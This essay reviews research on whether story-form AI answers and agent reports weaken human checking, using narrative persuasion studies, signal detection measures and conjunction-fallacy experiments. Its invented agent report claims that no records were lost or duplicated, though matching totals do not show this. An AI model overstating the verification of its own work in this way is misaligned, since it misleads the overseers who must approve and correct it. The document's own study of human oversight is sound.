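# Does storytelling in AI responses make people check them less?

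## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Narrative persuasion is the branch of psychology and communication research that studies how stories change what people believe. Researchers in this field have long claimed that people absorbed in a story argue against it less. AI models now write a great deal of text that people should check before acting on it, such as answers, advice, explanations and reports on the model's own work. If a model writes that text as a story, readers might become absorbed in it and catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

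Take an invented case. A company sets an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, to move 48,200 customer records from an old database to a new one overnight. The job fails partway, the agent gets it going again, and in the morning an engineer has to sign off on the result. The agent's report might read like this:

> About two-thirds of the way through, I noticed that the new database had started rejecting records. I worried that a restart would copy some customers twice, so I stopped everything and looked at the 312 rejected records. I opened twenty, and every one had a blank date of birth. I tried a placeholder date, but that broke the age checks, so I took it out. Then I changed the rule to allow blanks and continued from where I had stopped, and this time it worked. By four in the morning the new database had 48,200 records, the same as the old one, with no customers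 lost or duplicated.

Or it might read like this:

1. The new database rejected 312 records and the job stopped. Evidence: import log.
2. Blank dates of birth caused the rejections. Evidence: 20 of the 312 rejects, all blank.
3. Placeholder dates broke the age checks. Evidence: test results; change reversed.
4. The import finished after a rule change to allow blanks. Evidence: second import log.
5. No customer is missing or duplicated. Evidence: 48,200 records in each database.

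Both versions contain the same flaw, which is that equal totals do not show that the same customers arrived. The restart could have copied forty customers twice and dropped forty others, and the count would still be 48,200.

The engineer might check the list more carefully, because its fifth claim sits right beside evidence that does not support it, whereas the story mentions the danger of duplicates early and its happy ending makes the problem seem resolved. But the story might also get the closer check. Reading the word "evidence" five times may reassure a tired engineer, and someone following the plot might notice that the worry about duplicates never led to a check for them. The two versions also differ in layout, in the first-person voice and in how close each claim is to its support, so if engineers caught the flaw more often in the list, the numbering might be the reason. Few experiments,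 if any, vary story form alone while people check an AI's work.

### Stories and their near relations

A narrative, or story, is an account of connected events with characters, within limits of time and place. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) uses a similar definition, taken from earlier work on health communication. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a long review of the field, lists three ingredients: characters, events that unfold over time, and cause and effect between the events. The characters can be animals or humanised objects, so an AI agent can presumably be the main character in an account of its own work. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) also requires an open question, a conflict or an unfinished activity that leads the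 reader from a beginning to an end.

The first migration report meets all the criteria for a story, though a small one. If it were cut to "02:10 import stopped; 02:14 found 312 rejects; 02:40 changed rule; 02:55 import resumed", it would be a chronological report. The events would still be in order, but no one in it would have a goal, and the reader would have to supply most of the causes.

Anecdotes are harder to classify. "A client's import failed the same way last spring, and allowing blanks cured it" has the form of a very short story, and health researchers often study brief personal testimonials as narrative. But an anecdote also serves as evidence, and a reader can go wrong by generalising from that one client without being absorbed in the story. An experiment with anecdotes therefore has to separate the effect of absorption from the effect of generalising from one case.

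Fluent prose alone does not count as storytelling. "The import failed because the new database requires a date of birth, which older systems often leave optional" reads easily and gives a reason, but it tells no story. Some papers on AI-assisted decisions use "narrative explanation" for any paragraph in ordinary language on why the AI gave its answer. "Prose explanation" is a more accurate name for these.

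Green and Appel treat narrativity as a matter of degree. A text is more of a story when it has more of the usual story elements and when the writer handles them better. In several experiments they review, shuffling the order of a story's events made readers less absorbed. A status report of a hundred or so words is low on that scale, and findings from novels and films may not apply to it.

### Absorption, arguing back and checking

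Researchers call absorption in a story "transportation". Green and Brock describe it as "an integrative melding of attention, imagery, and feelings", all focused on the events of the story. They measure it with a questionnaire after reading, where people rate fifteen statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". They developed the scale using the true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall, which is very different from a story about a database import.

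Counterarguing means producing thoughts that dispute a message, either while taking it in or afterwards. Scrutiny is a broader term for the checking a reader does before accepting a claim, and it is what matters to the engineer's employer. Counterarguing is one sign of scrutiny, but finding errors and rejecting wrong answers are more direct signs. An engineer can doubt a claim and sign anyway, or can suspect nothing and run a duplicate check because the procedure requires one. In persuasion experiments, counterarguing usually means resistance to a position. Xu and colleagues, for example, used messages in favour of public investment in childcare. A state legislator who dislikes that policy and thinks up objections is counterarguing, whether or not the message contains any false statements.

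Human oversight here means people reviewing an AI system's output or conduct with the power to reject or correct it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a wider definition with the same two parts, in which people monitor the system and intervene when they see a risk. They judge oversight's effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), likewise calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so a signature at the bottom of the migration report would not be enough.

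People do this work in several settings. Raters compare a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train later models, so a rater's leniency can carry over into those models. Professionals act on AI advice. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a radiologist corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. Engineers review what agents have done. In AI debate, which researchers are still testing, two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge who knows less than they do. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically experts in the subject or people trained to spot AI failures. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony of relying on subject experts, since developers often build a system to do better than human experts and those same experts then have to oversee it.

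### The argument in four links

With these terms the worry comes down to a chain.

1. AI models answer, explain or report in story form.
2. Stories transport their readers.
3. Transported readers counterargue less.
4. Less counterarguing lets more errors through review.

Any link in the argument can be false even if the others are true. For example, if models mostly answer in lists and expository paragraphs, the effect of stories on readers hardly matters.

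Stories do not reliably transport people, either. Xu and colleagues gave separate samples the same story about two working parents struggling to find affordable childcare. The story transported a large sample of US adults less than a plain argument for the same policies did, but it transported a later online sample more.

It is hard to establish that transportation, or absorption in a story, reduces counterarguing, because most studies measure both in a single questionnaire after the reading is over. This method can't show which came first. The effect could run the other way, since a reader who starts out objecting may never become absorbed.

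The last link applies findings about opinions to errors. Gaube and colleagues note that catching an error depends on whether anyone could detect it, whether this overseer can, and what the overseer can then do about it. An engineer whose routine includes a duplicate check will find the flaw in the migration however gripping the report is, while one without access to the database may be unable to settle the matter whichever version of the report they read.

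Story-form answers could cause people to miss more errors even if a middle link in the chain fails. Xu and colleagues allow that stories may persuade without much help from transportation or counterarguing, and a story might, for instance, just be easier to read. Evidence against a middle link therefore counts only against this explanation of missed errors.

### Leniency and discrimination

Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of an AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. After the AI's style changes, the same reviewer accepts 90% and 55%. (These numbers are invented too.) Reliance, which is how often a person follows the AI whether it is right or wrong, has gone up. So has overreliance, which is following it when it is wrong. The reviewer's discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, has hardly changed.

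Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates the two things. Each answer leaves the reviewer with some impression of how sound it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, since some wrong answers look good and some right ones look doubtful. The reviewer accepts whatever clears a private threshold, the criterion. Discrimination is then the distance between the two averages in units of standard deviation, and its usual symbol is d′, or d-prime. A d-prime of zero means the reviewer cannot tell right from wrong at all. The formula is

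d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. Before the change this gives 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. Afterwards it gives 1.28 − 0.13, or about 1.2. What has moved is the criterion. Many authors recommend the measure c for this, as Stanislaw and Todorov note in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999). On that scale zero is neutral and negative values lean towards "yes". The reviewer went from about −0.3 to −0.7, which is to say the reviewer became more lenient.

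Now let the reviewer work through 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 55 |
| Right answers rejected | 180 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 780 | 855 |
| d-prime | about 1.1 | about 1.2 |

The reviewer misses fifteen more errors, yet their accuracy rises from 78% to 85.5% because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. A study that reported only accuracy would make the new style look like an improvement. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns against this measure, giving the example of two people who both have a d-prime of 2.0, though one scores 84% correct and the other 74%.

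Whether the new style does harm depends on the stakes. It leads people to accept 90 good answers they would otherwise have rejected, but also 15 more errors. On these numbers, it does net harm only if accepting an error is more than six times as bad as rejecting a good answer. That is probably not the case for restaurant tips, but it surely is for a haemorrhage on a head scan.

The reviewer could also have made the same 55 errors by still accepting 80% of right answers but accepting 55% of wrong ones. D-prime would then have dropped to about 0.7, meaning that the reviewer had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which calls for a different remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had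 lost the ability to see the faults.

Absorption in a story could plausibly make readers more lenient toward all claims or worse at telling true claims from false ones. Green and Brock suggest that transported readers are less motivated, or less able, to disbelieve what they read. Lower motivation seems likely to cause the first problem, while losing touch with the facts that contradict a claim should cause the second.

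D-prime is independent of leniency only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread. We can't check that from a single pair of acceptance rates, so the gap between 1.1 and 1.2 is not evidence of a real difference. Signal detection theory still suits oversight well. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs, and a LessWrong post, *Can we trust the judge*, proposes it for the human judges of AI debates.

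### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI inside some regulated products. The migration agent would probably not count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

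The AI Act's duty on awareness of automation bias is modest. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. How a system reports its work is part of its design, and a provider could perhaps meet the awareness duty with a printed warning, without changing how the system reports.

None of this applies yet. The rules were due to cover stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 (National Law Review), but an amending regulation took effect six days earlier. It moves the date for those systems to 2 December 2027 and sets 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2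 August 2030. Regulators will then have to find out whether overseers catch errors. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, regulators can use checklists, which are simple but may not work, or run experiments in each setting where people oversee AI, which takes far more resources.

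## Theories of how a story affects checking

A story might make a reader object less in several ways. It may use up the reader's attention, or be pleasant enough that the reader doesn't want to stop. It may make few explicit claims to dispute, hide the fact that someone wants to persuade, or make the reader like a character. Three models from communication research combine these causes differently. They deal mainly with how absorption affects counterarguing, and much less with whether a reader who objects less also misses more errors. Research on probability suggests that readers may also overestimate how likely a connected account is, even when they aren't absorbed in it.

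### The transportation-imagery model

Green and Brock start from the psychologist Richard Gerrig's comparison of reading a story to travelling. A traveller loses touch with some of what is at home and comes back a little changed. Similarly, an absorbed reader has less access to facts about the real world, including facts that contradict the story.

The next step rests on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and that disbelieving it takes effort. Absorbed readers are less able to make that effort, because contradicting facts don't come to mind and stopping to analyse a claim would interrupt the story. Green and Brock contrast absorption with elaboration, in which people apply their own knowledge and opinions to a message. An engineer who elaborates on "48,200 records, the same as the old one" thinks about what a matching total can and can't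 prove, while one absorbed in the night's events just feels relieved that the import worked.

Green and Brock add two causes that have more to do with how people write and present stories than with absorption. Stories often imply a belief without stating it, and they usually come as entertainment, so they give readers few prompts to think critically. A later version, which gave the model its name, puts more weight on mental pictures. The reader links a belief to a vivid image, and remembering the image later reinforces the belief.

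More recent work suggests that people absorbed in a story stay more aware of the real world than the original theory supposed. Green and Appel describe experiments in which viewers' attention to a film rose and fell, peaking at suspenseful moments. In another study, people who were more absorbed in a story also thought more about themselves and about the real world. Readers may therefore find it easier to recall facts that contradict a story than the original theory implies.

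A reviewer also reads with a task in mind, and one of Green and Brock's experiments tested how a task affects people reading a story. They gave students a short story about a boy and a dog on an island of ice. Some students read it as they would for fun, while others looked for words that a nine- or ten-year-old might not understand. Those looking for words reported less absorption, averaging 59.0 against 63.8 on a scale from 15 to 105. They also agreed slightly less with beliefs that the story implied, such as that people should lay down their lives for their best friend (4.65 against 4.86 on a seven-point scale).

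These differences are small, and looking for hard words is not the same as looking for false claims. Still, the result suggests that readers are less easily absorbed in a story when they have a task to do. The same instruction did not reduce absorption in an earlier experiment with the more gripping story of the murder in the shopping mall, but few status reports are that gripping. However, Green and Brock suggest that people who are bored or under stress may be keener to lose themselves in a story, even a fairly dull one, so a reviewer who has read many routine reports that day might welcome one that tells a story.

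### The extended elaboration likelihood model

The original elaboration likelihood model, by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, describes two ways messages persuade people. Those who think hard about a message judge it by its arguments, while others rely on surface cues and simple rules. Which way someone is persuaded depends partly on how much the topic matters to them.

Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, adapted the model to dramas that carry a health or social message. They argue that absorption in the story and responses to its characters should make the message more persuasive and suppress counterarguing when the message conflicts with what the audience already believes. They expect involvement in the topic to matter less than usual. According to Cohen's *Exploring Subtext Processing in Narrative Persuasion*, absorbed people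 produce fewer arguments against a story's persuasive subtext. For example, someone watching a soap opera to find out whether a couple will stay together may see one of them take an HIV test without thinking of arguments against testing.

Characters matter more in this theory than in the transportation-imagery model. Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, explains that people who identify with a character see events from that character's point of view and take on some of the character's beliefs. A viewer could do this and still have plenty of attention to spare.

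The condition about existing beliefs limits where the model applies. The engineer reading the migration report has no prior objection to the claim that the import succeeded, and probably hopes it did. Someone who asks a chatbot when a museum opens has no view about the answer. In both cases, a story has little counterarguing to suppress. The model fits better when an AI tells people something they already doubt, such as that a treatment they distrust would help them.

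Slater and Rouner's claim about involvement could matter more for oversight. Organisations often count on a reviewer's personal stake to keep them careful, such as a doctor's liability or an engineer's responsibility for the database. If the claim is right, that stake does less to keep reviewers careful when the information comes as a story.

A report can also combine story and argument. *Web-Based Behavioral Intervention Utilizing Narrative Persuasion for HIV Prevention Among Chinese Men* (Xin, Coulson and colleagues, 2021) describes the development of a programme that does this. Each session includes 15 to 20 minutes of Hong Kong men telling their own stories and 8 to 10 minutes of argument on the same theme. Xin and colleagues reason that hearing a story first could make people more receptive to the arguments, but the paper gives no results on whether the programme worked. If their reasoning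 holds, people might also read the evidence in an AI report less critically when the report opens with an account of a difficult night.

### The entertainment overcoming resistance model

In the third model, published in 2008, the communication researcher Emily Moyer-Gusé divides resistance to persuasion into several kinds and matches each with the part of a story that might overcome it. One kind is reactance, the resentment people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. Moyer-Gusé proposes that the story format reduces reactance because the audience doesn't notice an attempt to persuade, and that liking a character, or feeling something like friendship for one, has a similar effect. In her model, absorption and identification reduce counterarguing, and enjoyment keeps people from avoiding the message. A character who resembles the viewer and comes to harm can weaken the feeling that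 "it won't happen to me".

Most of this concerns health campaigns, where the audience may not want the message, whereas few people resent being told that 312 records failed to import. The part about characters applies more easily to AI responses, because an agent that writes "I worried" and "I stopped everything" makes itself the main character of its report. Green and Appel note the theory that people automatically respond to computers and AI systems as they would to other people. A reader could come to like such an agent and accept its claims without checking them.

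First-person narration could also make an AI somewhat less credible. In a set of studies that Green and Appel discuss, people who shared stories seemed warmer but less competent than people who shared statistics, and reviewers presumably care more about competence than warmth.

Readers' critical thoughts are harder to interpret when the narrator is also the main character. Absorbed readers sometimes argue with a character while accepting the story as a whole, as when a viewer objects to everything the villain says. An engineer might likewise disagree with the agent's decision to allow blank dates of birth but never question its false statement that no customers were lost. A researcher who counted critical thoughts would still record this engineer as an alert reader.

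### How to tell the causes apart

The models overlap so much that a finding of "less counterarguing" would fit all of them. But they propose different causes, which lead to different predictions and need different remedies.

One theory is that stories use up the attention readers need to tell strong arguments from weak ones. Absorbed readers should then treat the two more alike, so weak arguments would gain from being in a story and strong ones might lose. Schreiner, Appel and colleagues note that transportation theory gives the strength of arguments only a minor role in stories, and that one proposed reason is that absorbed readers lack the working memory to weigh them. Experimenters can test this by putting strong and weak facts into the same story. If the theory is right, readers would be worse at telling them apart, and asking readers to be stricter would not restore that ability.

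If readers don't object only because they don't want to interrupt a pleasant experience, they can still tell true claims from false ones. We would then expect them to object when the story ends, or when someone pays them to look for mistakes. Requiring a second reading would be an easy fix, but it might not fully work if Gilbert is right that people believe what they read by default, because readers would have to undo beliefs they had already formed.

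Another possibility is that people criticize stories less because stories contain so few explicit claims. If so, a story that spells out its claims should lose most of its advantage. This matters for AI because its answers and reports consist largely of explicit statements. Green and Appel themselves think absorption may not be the main mechanism when a story persuades through what its characters say rather than through what happens. The migration story includes an explicit statement that no customers were lost or duplicated, and the engineer can dispute it as easily as the fifth item in the list.

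If stories meet less resistance because their intent to persuade is hidden, telling people about that intent should remove the effect. The evidence so far suggests that hidden intent is not the full explanation, because a meta-analysis in Green and Appel's review found that stories met less resistance even when their purpose was obvious. Disclosure would also reveal little in an honest status report, though it could matter when someone has set up a chatbot to promote a view covertly.

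If readers check a story less because they like a character in it, the effect should depend on who tells the story. Readers should check the same events more strictly when the text says "the import script stopped" instead of "I stopped everything". Liking the character would probably make readers more willing to accept claims without making them worse at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. The remedy would then be to remove the character but keep the sequence of events.

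### Why detail makes a story convincing

A reader can misjudge a story without being absorbed, liking anyone or running short of attention. Each detail added to an account is one more thing that could be false. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two things are both true can never be higher than the probability of either one alone. Judging the combination to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy, and the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 how easily people commit it when the added detail supplies a cause or a motive.

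In one problem, students read about Mr. P., who owned an import-export company, had a conviction for smuggling and was under police investigation. They ranked four possible conclusions by probability. One was that Mr. P. had killed an employee, and for half of the students it included the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police". The version with the motive must be less probable, since there are other reasons to kill someone. Yet 50% of the students who saw the motive ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr. P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who didn't see it.

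Tversky and Kahneman isolated the causal link with a simpler problem. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students wrongly thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the person over 55 was someone else, so that age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

In ordinary English "probable" can mean little more than "plausible", so some of these students may have been answering a different question from the one they were asked. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a betting game that avoided the word. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and players won $25 if their chosen sequence turned up in twenty rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could not come up unless the shorter one did. Among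 students playing for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, about the same as the 62% who chose it hypothetically. But when another group saw the arguments for each choice written out, 76% picked the correct one.

Money made no difference in the game, and expertise does not guarantee that professional reviewers will avoid the error. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted 24 physicians, most of them residents at Stanford Hospital, with conjunction errors in their own questionnaire answers, few defended themselves and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Showing people the logic did help.

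Now take an AI report with five steps, each 90% likely to be true if the steps before it are true. The probability that the whole account is right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. A reader who goes by how natural each step seems after the last may feel about 90% sure of the whole. With ten such steps the true figure would be about 35%.

The 59% is the chance that all five claims in the report are right, but the engineer doesn't need all of them to be. All the customer records may have arrived even if the agent was wrong about why some failed at first. The 59% would also be the same if the five claims were in a numbered list. A story might add the sense that each event caused the next, which makes the whole account feel more likely than it is.

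There is some evidence from stories, as well as from probability problems, that causal connections make claims more believable. In work by the communication researcher Michael Dahlstrom, which Green and Appel describe, readers were more likely to believe a claim if it caused something later in the story than if it played no part in the plot. The difference lasted at least two weeks and did not depend on how absorbed the readers were. Jurors, too, seem to weigh evidence partly by whether it forms a good story. If causal connection is what misleads people, ordinary prose explanations full of "because" and "therefore" could mislead them just as well, even without characters or a plot.

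### When a story helps the checker

Readers are often right to trust a coherent account, because things that fit together tend to occur together. Tversky and Kahneman point out, for example, that a student is more likely to be in the top half of the class in both mathematics and physics than in the top half in one and the bottom half in the other. Two claims that are each 80% likely have a 64% chance of both being true if they are independent, and an 80% chance if they are always true or false together. Coherence can make a whole account as likely as its least likely part, but no more likely.

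Detail can also be evidence of a source's reliability. A witness who was there can usually supply more of it than one who was not, and an invented account is harder to keep consistent. Detail and consistency are weaker evidence when an AI wrote the account, because language models easily produce both whether or not the events took place. A reviewer therefore learns more by comparing the story with outside records than by checking whether it is coherent.

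A story can make that comparison easier. According to the migration story, the import stopped about two-thirds of the way through and the agent "continued from where I had stopped", so the second import log should begin at around record 32,000. If it begins at record 1, the agent ran the whole import again and may well have copied customers twice. The numbered list contains only the claim that the import finished after a rule change, so the engineer can't use it to make this check. An experimenter would have to include the restart point in both versions before attributing the difference to the story form, but people who write up events in order may well include such details more often.

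Stories can also provoke doubt. In research that Green and Appel review, readers found a story less realistic and less engaging when it was set in the past but contained modern technology. They also discuss the idea that people become critical when a story contradicts their own experience. An engineer who has seen dozens of failed imports might notice a false step that a beginner would miss. Adornetti discusses two studies that offer weaker evidence, in which people watched an episode of *The X-Files* about a global conspiracy. The episode did not make them more inclined to believe in conspiracies, and in one study the viewers agreed slightly less with two of the relevant beliefs than people who answered before watching. Adornetti objects that the researchers did not measure what the groups believed beforehand, so the viewers may have been more sceptical from the start.

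Contrary to the usual worry, stories may make people less likely to pick up false facts. Green and Appel report experiments by Lisa Fazio and colleagues in which people repeated more errors on a later quiz after reading false facts in lists than after reading them in stories. How absorbed people were in the stories did not affect how many errors they picked up.

Less counterarguing can be good for people when the advice is sound. Xin and colleagues used stories because men at high risk of HIV tend to argue against sound advice to use condoms. An AI user who disputes a correct answer about a drug interaction could also come to harm. Counting counterarguments can't show whether a story reduced objections to true claims or to false ones.

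None of these theorists had AI answers in mind. Extended to them, their ideas suggest roughly the following.

| Theory | Casual user reading a story-form answer | Paid reviewer reading a story-form report |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation-imagery | Misses more errors if the story is absorbing, which a short factual answer rarely is | Little effect during an active search for errors; more when the work is dull |
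| Extended elaboration likelihood | Objects less to claims they would otherwise dispute; little change on neutral facts | Same pattern, and a personal stake gives less protection than usual |
| Entertainment overcoming resistance | Resists advice less if the narrator is likeable and the intent hidden | May go easy on a likeable narrator; disclosure adds little |
| Conjunction fallacy | Overrates detailed causal accounts, absorbed or not | Makes the same error despite pay; judging claims one by one and combining the odds should help |
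| Stories as an aid to checking | Doubts a story that clashes with experience, but seldom looks anything up | Catches more errors if there are records to compare with the story |

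## Laboratory experiments with stories written by people

Most experiments on narrative persuasion measure what people believe after a story, not whether they checked it. In the few that come closer to measuring checking, readers marked passages that seemed false, weighed strong and weak facts, or took a quiz after reading a story with errors in it. People wrote all the stories, and no one was reviewing an AI's work. These experiments mainly test the third link of the argument, that absorbed readers dispute less, and some also bear on the fourth, that they then miss more errors.

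### Circling the false notes

Green and Brock invented a checking task called "Pinocchio circling". Sixty-nine students at Ohio State University read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story about a psychiatric patient's attack on a little girl, adapted from *How We Die* by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland. The students then filled in questionnaires, including ones about their beliefs and their absorption in the story. Finally, they went back through the text and circled every "false note", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. They had practised on a sample paragraph and could circle as much or as little as they liked.

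The researchers then split the students at the median absorption score. The more absorbed half circled 4.1 passages on average, and the less absorbed half circled 10.5. Measured in lines of text, the averages were 6.7 and 17.2. Students who generally enjoy hard thinking circled no more than the others, so the less absorbed half probably didn't circle more just because they were more thoughtful.

This result suggests that absorbed readers are more lenient, which looks a lot like reviewers missing errors. But it can't show that they are worse at telling true from false, because the task had no answer key. The story came from a true account, and Green and Brock do not describe planting any mistakes in it. A student who circled ten passages may have found ten real weaknesses or none. If nearly everything in the story was accurate, the absorbed readers may even have been closer to the truth.

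The difference between the groups is also uncertain. Individual students circled anywhere from 0 to 48 passages, so a few who circled many could account for much of the gap between two groups of about thirty. The order of the tasks may also have mattered, because students who had just told the experimenters that a story was gripping might have felt awkward about circling many passages in it.

Green and Brock came up with the circling task because the usual measure of counterarguing had failed. In persuasion experiments, people often list the thoughts they had while reading, and researchers sort these into favourable and unfavourable. This works for an essay on compulsory final exams, where a student might write that the exams are a bad idea. After the murder story, students wrote things like "Horrifying" and "The sister will be emotionally scarred for life", which are neither for nor against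 anything the story implied. Other studies that find few counterarguments after a story may have the same problem, since their readers may have accepted the message or may just have been thinking about the characters.

The researchers also told some students that the story was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In a later experiment with 274 students, they told a third group that it was a physician's dream. The label made no difference to how absorbed the students were and little difference to what they believed afterwards. In the circling experiment, it made no reliable difference to how much they circled.

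However, many students had not registered the label. In the circling experiment, 25 of the 69 could not say correctly whether they had been told the story was true. Among those who could, readers of the supposed newspaper report agreed more with the story on two of the four sets of beliefs. In their last experiment, which used the story about the boy and the dog, Green and Brock therefore had students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading, and nearly all of them remembered the answer. The label still had no effect. Calling a story fiction is different from warning that it contains errors, but the result suggests that a line about the source at the top of a text may have little effect once people are reading.

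### Strong and weak facts inside a story

In *Strategic Storytelling*, Krause and Rucker (2020) had 397 US adults read about an invented phone called the Moonstone. Some people got only strong facts, such as that the phone could withstand a fall of up to 30 feet, while others got only weak facts, such as that it could withstand a fall of up to 3 feet. Half of the participants read only the facts, and the other half read them as part of a story about the phone.

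According to *Facts and stories* (2019), a news release about the research, weak facts were more persuasive inside the story, while strong facts were more persuasive on their own. A repeat of the experiment with 389 adults gave similar results. In a third experiment, 293 people read about an invented flu medicine in a laboratory, and the researchers asked whether they would give their email address to receive more information. When strong facts stood alone, 34% agreed, compared with 18% when the same facts were in a story. Most people are reluctant to hand out their email address, so this request measured behavior as well as opinion.

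Krause argues that stories persuade partly by "disrupting the ability to evaluate facts". The results fit the theory that stories use up readers' attention. If the story had only made people feel better about the phone, it should have made both strong and weak facts more persuasive.

For a reviewer, this is the most worrying pattern a story could produce. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reviewer accepts 80% of an agent's well-supported claims and 30% of its badly supported ones. When the agent starts to report in story form, the reviewer accepts 65% and 45%. If the reviewer sees 1,000 claims, 100 of them badly supported, the results are as follows.

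| | Plain report | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Badly supported claims accepted | 30 | 45 |
| Well-supported claims rejected | 180 | 315 |
| All claims accepted | 750 | 630 |
| d-prime | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |

The reviewer now approves fewer claims overall but 50% more bad ones. A manager who looked only at the approval rate would think that reviews had become stricter. Telling the reviewer to be tougher would not solve the problem, because with a d-prime of 0.5, getting back to approving only 30 bad claims would mean rejecting about half of the good ones.

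Krause and Rucker's readers were not judging whether the facts were true, though. They could not check whether a Moonstone survives a 30-foot drop, and the weak facts were merely unimpressive. For the engineer, the closest equivalent to strong and weak facts is good and poor evidence. "Every customer ID in the old database is also in the new one" is a strong reason to think that no customers are missing, whereas "both databases have 48,200 records" is a weak one. A story that made this difference harder to see would make the engineer's job harder, but the experiments did not test how people judge evidence that a claim is true.

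Suspicion of the story could also explain part of the result. It is hard to believe that a phone can survive a 30-foot fall. People might accept that claim in a bare specification but become suspicious when it appears in a story that is obviously trying to sell them something. This would explain why the strong facts were less persuasive in a story, but not why the weak facts were more persuasive.

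The consumer researcher Jennifer Escalas had already found something similar in *Self-Referencing and Persuasion* (2007). People who thought analytically about how an advertised product related to them responded better to strong arguments than to weak ones. Those who imagined themselves using the product, as if in a story, responded well to both. But they supplied much of the story themselves, whereas someone reading an AI's report gets the story ready-made.

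Schreiner and colleagues found that stories with strong arguments persuaded people more than stories with weak ones, although the effect depended on the attitudes people started with. This is compatible with the phone experiments if stories reduce the effect of argument strength without eliminating it.

Where the facts appear in a story also seems to matter. *Fact versus Fiction*, by Krause-Galoni and Rucker, reports a series of experiments with advertisements in which readers thought more about a story's arguments when these were grouped together. Grouping them did not make readers less absorbed, which is a problem for the theory that absorption itself uses up the attention people need to judge facts. Perhaps people just pass over facts more easily when they are scattered through a plot. The migration agent, for instance, mentions the rejected records near the start and the matching totals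 only at the end. It could tell the same story with all its evidence in a single paragraph.

### False facts learned from fiction

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories containing information about the real world, some of it deliberately false, and tested their general knowledge after a short delay. Readers gave some of the stories' errors as answers, even when the errors contradicted well-known facts. For example, if a character mentioned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, some readers who knew better would later answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital.

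In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio tried to keep students from picking up errors from stories. They first warned students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on the stories just as much. Next they warned everyone and gave some students stories written at the reading level of eleven- and twelve-year-olds. The simpler text should have left these students more attention for checking, but they picked up as many errors as those who read a harder version.

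Asking students to press a key each time they detected an error while reading did reduce the number of errors they repeated on the test. Dreyer (2013), summarising the experiments on the blog OnFiction, writes that the researchers prompted students after every sentence. Students still repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed.

The result with the easier stories suggests that readers miss errors because they aren't looking for them, rather than because the story uses up their attention. Marsh and Fazio conclude that readers don't check fiction for accuracy on their own, but can if someone keeps reminding them.

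This result isn't necessarily reassuring, even though finding mistakes is a reviewer's job, because the warned students also knew there were errors to find and it made no difference. An engineer who knows that AI agents make mistakes is in much the same position as those students. The students who did better had to make a decision about each sentence, which few people do when they read a status report.

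Drawing readers' attention to possible errors in a story can backfire. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) drew readers' attention to statements in a story that they needed to judge. Some of these statements concerned familiar facts, so readers had a fair chance of spotting the mistakes, but drawing attention to an error made them more likely to repeat it later. One possible reason is that people remember a statement better after looking at it closely, whether or not they decided it was false.

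All these studies measure what people remember, but a reviewer has to decide what to approve. Someone can notice a mistake and reject it, yet still give it as an answer a week later. People can also approve a mistake and then forget it, so the error wouldn't show up on a quiz even though it may badly damage a database.

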